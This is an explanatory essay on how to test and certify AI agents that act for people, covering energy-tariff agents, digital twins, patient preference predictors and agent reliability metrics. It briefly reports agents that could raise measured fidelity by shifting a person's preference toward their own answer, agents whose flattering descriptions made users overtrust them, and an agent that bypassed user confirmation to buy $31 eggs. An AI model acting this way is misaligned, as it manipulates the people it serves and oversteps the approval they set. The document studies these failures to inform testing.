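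The results were most likely better because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the rest. People's answers about their job and income narrow down what they might plausibly say about their pension, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about matters that the personal data barely covered. A certification test for a bounded domain would be more like the German case, because the agent would predict tariff choices from earlier tariff choices. The same design can overstate an agent's accuracy if a held-back question nearly repeats one the agent has already seen. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions when they prepared their data, and a certifier would have to do the same.

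Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found that relevance matters more than volume. On personality questions, twins given only the most relevant facts did nearly as well as twins given all the available facts. Twenty good questions about electricity contracts may therefore help the tariff agent more than 500 about life in general.

The format of the data also affects accuracy. With the full data, all three of Kinzinger and Hartmann's models were more accurate when they received the original questions and answers than when they received a written summary of the person. The largest gap was for Gemma 4, which scored 0.788 with the original questions and answers and 0.703 with the summary. A summary is easier for the person to check, but it may leave out details that the agent needs.

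#### Low error without a personal model

An agent can have a low average error and still have learned nothing about the person it acts for. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), using the social-media posts of 125 people. They gave each person's posts to language models, asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person, and compared the resulting trait scores with the person's real scores. As controls, they ran the models without posts and drew scores at random from a large survey population.

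GPT-4 with the posts estimated openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws. Two much smaller models had an error of 0.47 without the posts. The people in this sample were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that gives everybody a high score will have a low average error. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

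All four models are old or small by current standards, and a better one might get more from the posts. Whatever model is tested, people with unusual preferences most need a personal model, but they are so few that errors about them barely change an average score. A certifier should therefore report those errors separately and include a control run in which the agent has no personal data.

Correlations can also overstate how well an agent knows a person, depending on how the tester computes them. Zhang and Ma computed them in two ways across 17 tasks. Correlations across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers could produce. Correlations across one person's answers to several questions were medium to large. An agent can raise its correlation under the second method by knowing that nearly everyone rates some items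 higher than others, which takes no knowledge of the individual.

#### Whether to copy mistakes

Twins also tend to be better informed and more logical than the people they represent. One scenario in Zhang and Ma's study involves a vaccine that carries a risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse it, while refusal rates among the twins of the five models with reported figures ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Psychologists class many such refusals as omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing.

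A proxy that accepted the vaccine for someone who would have refused it has low fidelity, even if most doctors would approve of the choice. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the principal wanted from the agent. Few households would want the tariff agent to reproduce their arithmetic mistakes, but many would object if it overrode their dislike of variable prices because the expected saving was higher. The specification should state which kinds of departure the principal accepts, because a test can only count disagreements, not identify which ones the principal would welcome.

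### Why people trust agents they helped to build

The simplest test would be to ask people whether the agent represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK for household energy, the domain of the invented tariff agent. One participant, who couldn't make sense of tariffs, would have been "quite happy to let AI go ahead" and pick one.

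Each person first completed a survey about their values, personality and home, from which GPT-5 wrote a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and added anything they thought was missing. They then gave their views on several energy proposals and saw the agent's answers to the same questions. One proposal offered a third off the bill in return for a limit on power use between 4 and 7 p.m. on winter weekdays. When the agent's answer was clearly wrong, Fell used the participant's comments to revise the description and, if there was time, ran the question again.

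Afterwards the participants answered another survey with five new scenarios, and Fell had the agents answer the same scenarios separately. The participants had not seen their agents' answers. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

Those answers were much less impressive. Some agents always took the same side as their person, but one was on the wrong side almost every time. Strong support met strong opposition only once, though milder disagreement was common. People sometimes chose the neutral option, but the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to express strong views. When asked what discount they would want on solar power from a local school, people gave widely varying figures, while the agents' figures clustered around the middle of the scale. Because there were so few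 participants, Fell treats these counts as illustrations of a pattern, not as estimates of how often agents fail.

Some of the agents' errors were systematic. One scenario involved slowing the charging of all electric cars by 25% during long spells of low renewable generation. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews had not covered car charging, and the agents relied on general arguments about managing the grid. Agents matched people's choices best where the participants agreed with one another, which is also where an agent needs to know least about the individual.

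Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because taking part made people more confident without making the agents reliably accurate. The interviews usually ended after a successful revision, so participants left having seen mostly good answers. Fell suggests that confidence also rose because people tend to accept flattering general statements as personal, value what they helped to make, and may prefer a nobler version of their own opinion. One participant thought that discounted tariffs for poorer households should push them to use power at cheaper times. The agent stressed how hard that could be for those households, and the participant decided it had captured "everything that I would want".

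This small study of one model can't show how common the problem is, but it is enough to show that satisfaction is the wrong measure of fidelity. A certifier should keep the principal's approval out of the score and rely on decisions the principal made before seeing the agent's answer. Fell also suggests restricting agents to actions for which they have demonstrated good alignment, which is close to what a certificate for a bounded domain would do.

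### Whether people can correct their agents

There is still a good case for involving the principal, because nobody else is better placed to spot a false assumption about them. In Fell's interviews, two agents supported discounted energy for households on benefits when their participants did not, and the participants could say so and have the description changed. If people can see and change the agent's record of them at any time, early mistakes needn't last.

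*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that interviews them, keeps a written memory of their views and joins group discussions for them. The agent writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed joint statements. The user can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings, and a weekly email points out the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented them.

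Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. It is hard to assume that the rest were satisfied, because Low and colleagues found that opinions within a discussion were more alike when agents wrote them on their own from memory (average similarity 0.745) than when they were based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

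Similar opinions are only indirect evidence of misrepresentation, and just 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. Still, the two studies point to the same weakness. A user can see that their agent has got one fact wrong, but can't see that it leans the same way as everybody else's. A certifier can detect this by comparing agents across many people.

Corrections can also overshoot. One of Fell's participants opposed discounted energy tariffs in the interview, and the agent's description then included that view. When a related proposal came up later, the agent opposed it but the participant was neutral. A correction should therefore be followed by new tests on similar cases, as well as a repeat of the case that went wrong.

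### When preferences are unsettled, change or are part of a negotiation

All of these tests assume that the person has a preference for the agent to match, but people often don't, particularly on dull subjects such as electricity contracts. Fell's participants sometimes liked the agent's answer better than their own and changed their minds. An agent can therefore raise its measured fidelity by shifting the person's preference towards its answer, even though it is supposed to adapt to the person.

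Recording the person's choice first prevents the agent's suggestion from influencing it in a test. A tester could also measure that influence by showing the suggestion beforehand to a random half of the participants and comparing their choices with those of the other half. If people give a different answer every time, a fidelity score means little, and the agent should defer or use a default set out in the specification. The tests should include such cases, because Fell's agents took a firm position even for people who had none.

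Settled preferences can also change. Zhang and Ma tested whether a model can allow for this, using data collected from the same people at several points in the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and describing current events made almost no difference. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told. An agent that knows today's date evidently still needs to ask the person again.

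When a person edits their agent, the site that Low and colleagues run cannot distinguish fixing a mistake from a change of mind. Low and colleagues propose asking the person which it was. For a certifier, a mistake counts against the agent's score, whereas a change of mind means the score was right when measured but is now out of date. Either way, the site does not apply the correction to opinions the agent has already submitted.

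People may also have reasons not to tell their agent everything. An electricity contract often affects several people in one home, whose wishes may conflict. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each have an agent, with the joint decision being the average of what the agents ask for. Each person decides how much to reveal, and revealing more takes more effort. The agent's expected estimate of what person $m$ wants is

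$$E[\theta'_m] = \lambda(\alpha_m)\,\theta_m + [1 - \lambda(\alpha_m)]\,\mu_G$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the person's true preference, $\theta'_m$ is the agent's estimate of it, $\mu_G$ is the model's assumption about people in general, and $E$ is the expected value. The person reveals an amount $\alpha_m$ between 0 and 1, and the agent gives the true preference a weight of $\lambda(\alpha_m)$. If the person reveals nothing, the agent acts as it would for the average person.

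Suppose two housemates want the heating at 21°C and 17°C, and their agents assume that everyone wants 19°C. The heating is set to the average of the agents' requests, so if neither housemate reveals a preference, it is set at 19°C. If the one who wants 21°C reveals enough for the agent to weight that preference equally with its assumption, the agent asks for 20°C and the average rises to 19.5°C. If the other housemate then does the same, the second agent asks for 18°C and the heating returns to 19°C, even though both have made an effort to reveal their preferences. Had both wanted 21°C, either could have left that effort to the other. Chen and colleagues find more generally that people reveal more when their preferences conflict than when they agree. Their result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that real households behave this way.

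If people withhold some of their preferences, an agent may score badly on fidelity because its principal chose to say little, which isn't the software's fault. Chen and colleagues let people withhold preferences but not lie about them, yet averaging preferences also rewards exaggeration. When both preferences are fully revealed, the housemate who likes it warmer could claim to want 25°C and get the 21°C they actually want. An agent that faithfully repeated the 25°C would pass any test based on what its principal says. The tester would learn more from where that housemate sets the thermostat when the other is away.

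## Deciding for a patient who can no longer speak

All the tests of fidelity so far depend on asking the person what they would choose. In hospitals, someone often has to decide for a patient who can't answer. About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision comes up, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026).

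When a patient can no longer speak, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should make the choice the patient would have made if able. A proxy agent would have the same task, and its domain could be very narrow, such as whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. But unlike a household, which can complain about a bad tariff and switch again, an unconscious patient cannot correct the agent or confirm that it was right.

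Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority. The surrogate first follows what the patient said or wrote while competent, ideally in an advance directive, a document giving instructions for this situation. Without such guidance, the surrogate infers the patient's preference from their values and earlier choices. If nobody knows enough for that, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most. A prediction of the patient's preference belongs at the second step, so an agent's specification should require a search for a directive first. Many patients have no directive, and existing ones are often vague or don't fit the decision.

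### How often human surrogates are right

Researchers can't compare a surrogate's decision with the wishes of a patient who is already incapacitated, so they test patient-surrogate pairs while the patient can still answer. The patient says which treatments they would want in a hypothetical scenario, such as a coma after a major stroke, and the surrogate separately predicts those answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

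*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on dementia and found that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71%. The middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. The 100% came from eight pairs in a study with only three options for care, after the surrogates had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. Only 33% of the surrogates predicted accurately when they heard a verbal description instead. Accuracy also varied by condition in another study in the review, where surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia but only 36% of the time about stroke.

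It isn't clear that talking beforehand helps. Clayton and colleagues found five studies in which discussion or planning improved surrogates' predictions. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, talking may make families overconfident, just as people who helped build Fell's energy agents became more confident than the agents' answers justified.

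### How 71% can be close to chance

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, write that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated. That seems to contradict a median of 71%. But when most people want the same thing, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient will often be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

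$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs who agree, and $p_e$ is the share who would agree if each surrogate's answer were unrelated to their patient's but the overall proportions of yes and no stayed the same. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose 71% of patient-surrogate pairs agree on a yes-or-no decision. If half of each group says yes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.42. If 80% of each group says yes, chance agreement is 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) and kappa drops to 0.09. So 71% agreement can reflect fair knowledge of the patient or almost none.

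*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) shows the difference with real answers. The study interviewed 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Michigan emergency department, where the patients had come for something other than a stroke. Each patient chose between two options in four imagined strokes, and the surrogate answered separately. One option was always a standard clot-dissolving drug. In the last two scenarios, the alternative was to join a research trial. One of these trials was adaptive, meaning that the odds of getting each treatment would shift towards whichever was working better.

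| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates who matched their patient | Score for giving every patient the majority's answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Predicting the majority's answer for every patient was more accurate than the surrogates' predictions in all four scenarios. The comparison somewhat favours the majority's answer, because that answer comes from the same patients it is scored on. Even so, the surrogates were poor at identifying patients who differed from the majority. Only two of the 19 patients who wanted the clot-removal procedure had a surrogate who said so.

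Bryant and colleagues point out that kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They also calculated Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such cases. It was 0.96, 0.87 and 0.63 for the first three scenarios and −0.01 for the adaptive trial. Both descriptions of surrogates are therefore accurate. They usually give the right answer where most patients agree, but they may add little where patients differ, which is where a hospital most needs to know what the individual wants.

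The surrogates' average certainty that they had matched the patient fell only from 8.4 out of 10 in the easiest scenario to 7.5 in the adaptive trial, where they did no better than chance. A certifier should therefore report an agent's results separately for each decision, next to the majority's answer and the surrogates' score, and give no credit for confidence alone.

### Wishes that change before anyone needs them

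Even an accurate record of what a patient once wanted may be out of date. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. These changes were associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis.

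Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, so their result doesn't mean that half of all wishes are worthless. Patients who answered more often had more chances to change, and in the better studies the share who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra assessment. Some wishes are steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, found that the importance of extending life was stable for 61% and the importance of comfort for 86%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable over time.

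Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on recorded preferences. This weakens the case for an agent trained on old emails at least as much as the case for an old directive. Unlike the tariff agent, which can ask the household again before each switch, a medical agent can't ask the patient again before each decision. Its certificate should therefore limit how old the patient's data may be and require a new interview after a serious diagnosis, while the patient can still give one.

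### Predicting from a population or from one person

If the majority's preference can predict a patient's choice more accurately than a relative can, a computer could make the prediction. Rid and Wendler formally proposed such a tool, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. They would then fit a statistical model relating these characteristics to the choices people made. For an incapacitated patient, the model would estimate the probability that someone with the patient's characteristics would want the treatment.

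The main objection concerns autonomy, the patient's right to decide according to their own values. Critics say that even a correct prediction fails to respect this right if it rests on other people's answers rather than the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as medical records, emails and social-media posts. They could add the patient's answers to treatment questionnaires and, where necessary, accounts from relatives. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the family should have.

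The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no directive. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. The population model might predict that most similar women would refuse it, while a P4 trained on S's own writing might predict that she would accept it. The important question for her family is whether the P4's prediction really reflects S's own preferences.

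### What the accuracy tests have measured

In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledged in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. The closest results come from other systems, and none involves patients who had lost capacity.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in a medical record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%. The result is useful because hospitals face this decision, but its strength depends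 on how divided the participants were, since a model that always predicts the majority's answer would score 68% if 68% of them wanted CPR.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simulated patients in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They generated 50 patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Each simulated patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of another 20. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng and colleagues simulated 605 patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after five. But a simulated patient's preferences come from a statistical model and don't shift with fear, pain or a new prognosis, so real patients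 would probably be harder to predict.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported less encouraging results. It asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, which is a moral choice about others rather than a decision about their own care. Giving language models some of a person's answers as examples produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other answers. A small neural network fitted to 20 examples from the same person reached 82% accuracy. The examples evidently contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it. A developer who assumes that a language model is the best predictor may therefore choose the wrong tool.

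### Whether a personal predictor is needed at all

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails no matter what evidence the patient has left. Suppose S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family can read the message without a model. Fine-tuning a model on the message even makes the evidence worse, because it removes information about whether S was joking, how long ago she wrote it and to whom.

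If S wrote nothing relevant, the model will still answer, drawing on patterns from its general training. At best, the answer is a population prediction of the kind the P4 was supposed to improve on. It may also mislead her family, because the model has learned to write like S and they could mistake the style for evidence of her wishes.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements mean.

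Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper came out a month before Marchegiani's, but it answers similar doubts from earlier critics. They treat accuracy as an empirical question and note that human surrogates have failings too. As evidence that models can learn people's preferences, they cite the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, which were about 85% accurate. Marchegiani objects that those twins had access to the interview as they answered, whereas a fine-tuned model would not. The figure is also adjusted for people's own inconsistency and doesn't come from treatment decisions, so it is weak evidence for the P4.

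Her dilemma is convincing for emails and social-media posts but weaker for structured choices. Suppose a patient has answered 20 questions about trading length of life against independence, and none of them matches the decision the doctors now face. Together, the answers may still show how much time the patient would give up to stay independent. Relatives would struggle to work that out by reading them. The neural network fitted to kidney choices shows that a simple model can make use of such answers, and its prediction would still rest on the patient's own choices.

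A patient who can answer 20 such questions could probably also write a directive. Funer and Hempeler think a directive would be better, because it is a decision the patient has made, while a prediction is only evidence about what they might have decided. On this view, a clear and applicable directive outranks a prediction, however accurate the prediction is. The predictor is most useful for decisions that the directive doesn't cover.

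### Training an agent as one's own proxy

The person can also build the agent while they are still able to correct it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tried this in four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68. They built a prototype, ACPAgent, to act as each participant's proxy in advance care planning, the process of working out and recording wishes for future treatment. Six of the 15 had nobody they trusted to be their proxy.

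Participants gave their preferences to their agents, which ran on GPT-4o. They then made decisions about CPR in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in disagreement. The participants and their agents agreed on 86.7% of decisions, or 65 of 75 if everyone answered all five.

That is higher than most surrogates score, but the task was easier. The agent was applying preferences that its principal had just given it, and the scenarios ranged from a good prognosis to a very poor one. A fixed rule that accepted CPR in the two milder scenarios and refused it in the three severe ones might have done nearly as well. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives the same 86.7% for an early prototype that its researchers are now extending. Before anyone relies on that number, the researchers should repeat the test months later with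 unfamiliar scenarios and compare the agent with the fixed rule.

The participants disagreed about what such an agent should be for. Some wanted help working out their wishes or learning about the choices ahead. Others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute, or deciding for them with a human approving the decision. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks for them in planning conversations.

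### Advice to a surrogate or authority to decide

A certificate for advice is feasible if it covers a few named decisions, such as CPR in advanced dementia. Testers could recruit competent people, record their choices, and ask surrogates to predict those choices with and without the agent's help. The agent would have to make the surrogates' predictions more accurate and do better than assuming that each person wants what most people choose, particularly for people with unusual wishes. It should also report when it has no relevant evidence about the patient. An agent that only retrieves the patient's past statements would be easier to certify, because a tester can check that its quotations are genuine and that it hasn't missed statements supporting the opposite choice.

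Those tests can't justify giving an agent authority to decide. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can fully verify any method, human or artificial, on incapacitated patients, because some die and those who recover may no longer want what they wanted before. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. This would provide better evidence than hypothetical choices by healthy people, but it leaves out everyone who never recovers.

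There are reasons to hold an agent to a higher standard than human surrogates, who have authority despite facing the same problem. A relative can notice that the patient's condition has changed, question the doctors and answer for the decision. An agent used in many hospitals could also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients. Mistakes either way are severe, since withholding CPR can end a life the patient wanted to continue, and attempting it can prolong one they wanted to end. When the tariff agent is unsure, it can leave the old contract in place, but an agent deciding about CPR has no equally safe default.

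The case for letting an agent decide is strongest for patients with no surrogate. Funer and Hempeler report a proposal to let an algorithm decide for these patients, assuming it performs well. Otherwise, the decision may fall to a doctor or public guardian who has never met the patient, so almost any personal evidence would be an improvement. But these patients also have nobody who knows them well enough to notice a wrong prediction. The agent could give its evidence to the doctor or guardian and leave the decision to them.

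A predictor meant only to advise can end up with authority over the decision. Rid and Wendler suggested that a hospital could use one to inform discussion, to set a weak default that a surrogate may reject, or to set a strong default that stands unless there is a compelling reason against it. A certifier should treat a strong default as authority. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that doctors might feel bound even by optional advice, because courts put substituted judgement ahead of the patient's best interests.

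Patients and families seem open to advice from a preference predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor involved if they lost capacity. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using one, although a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

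Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the P4 draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve before they lose capacity. Of the P4's uses, this is the one a certifier could test most fully. The person can reject a wrong prediction, and the signed document counts as their own decision. To keep people from simply accepting a plausible draft, the certifier could have them answer the main questions before they see it.

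## Testing whether the agent acts consistently and within its rules

An agent can have an accurate model of its principal and still act badly. The invented tariff agent might know that a household wants a fixed price and usually sign the right contract, but occasionally misread a price or forget to ask about medical equipment. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures only a system's capability. A claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. The specification provides the first two, and the certifier's tests have to provide the evidence.

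### Why an average success rate is not enough

Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest. A tester picks a task at random and has each agent attempt it eight times. The first agent succeeds all eight times with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the second, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 58%.

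A third agent with the same average might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its chance of eight successes is 90%, and its failures are also easier to deal with, because the certifier can look for what the failed tasks have in common and exclude such tasks from the domain.

The general formula for this repeated-success rate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

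Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$, and $k$ is the number of attempts. The measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A similarly named measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep the one that works, but not to a household whose agent signs contracts, because the household can't discard the bad ones after signing.

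The formula assumes repeated attempts at the same task. If the tester drew a new task at random for each attempt, all three agents would have a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight. A household whose circumstances barely change gives the tariff agent nearly the same task every quarter, so eight attempts at one task reasonably approximate two years of service for that household.

Real tasks also vary in wording, and the services an agent relies on sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore measures the repeated-success rate and also tests agents with graded levels of altered tasks and infrastructure failures.

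### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a broader approach in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with 12 metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

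#### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions:

$$C_t = (2s_t - 1)^2$$

Here $C_t$ is the score for task $t$, and $s_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The overall score is the average across all tasks. If the agent succeeds in four runs out of five, $s_t$ is 0.8 and the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, so a tariff agent that always picked the wrong tariff would get a perfect consistency score. The score means little unless the certifier also reports the success rate.

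An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. Outcome-consistency scores from the first preprint are therefore not comparable with current ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the types of action an agent takes across runs, the order of those actions, and how much cost and time vary. Unlike the outcome, the order doesn't always need to be the same. The tariff agent may check a licence before or after it compares prices, but it must never end the old contract before the new one starts. A certifier should test for that error instead of rewarding an agent for repeating the same order every time.

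#### Robustness

A robust agent keeps working when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. The tester first measures accuracy under normal conditions, $\text{Acc}_0$, then accuracy after a change, $\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

The change might be a fault such as a timeout, a new format such as a different way of writing dates, or a rewording such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. But the formula compares averages, so an agent that starts failing ten tasks and starts passing ten others still scores 1, and a certifier should therefore count the tasks on which the result changed.

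#### Predictability

People can rely on an imperfect agent more safely if its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which results to check.

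The Brier score combines the two:

$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. An agent that claims 50% confidence on every task scores 0.75, so an agent with a lower score would have done better by always claiming 50%.

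This metric is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that is always 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it can appear to become more predictable just by solving more tasks.

#### Safety

Safety has a narrow meaning here, covering how often an agent breaks its rules and how serious the consequences are. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation, where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The combined score is

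$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Compliance testing counts violations even when they do no harm. Suppose the tariff agent picks the best tariff using last month's prices, which happen not to have changed. The outcome is right, but the agent broke its rule on evidence and may choose wrongly next time if prices have changed. Rabanser and colleagues say that the agent that bought the $31 eggs bypassed user confirmation and that compliance testing could have given early warning of this, although such claims are easier to make afterwards.

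Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get an excellent overall score.

But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. One agent might commit a high-severity violation in 1 task out of 100, and another a low-severity violation in 4 out of 100. Both score 0.99, but a household would prefer the second. Counting high-severity violations separately avoids this problem.

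### What the Princeton experiment tested

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on the GAIA validation set, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database while following the airline's policy. They used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

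In the paper, the researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. If a model had a randomness setting, they set it to zero, but results still varied for technical reasons such as server load. They also ran the tasks with injected faults, with renamed fields and altered formats, and with five paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

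The current scores are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below compares three models, using Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku* for the oldest, *GPT-5.2* for a model from December 2025, and *Agent* for GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
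| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Safety (kept separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

### What the experiment found

Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended questions, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure could also explain the difference. If structure is the reason, the result supports certifying agents for bounded domains, because switching a tariff is much more like changing a booking than like researching an open question.

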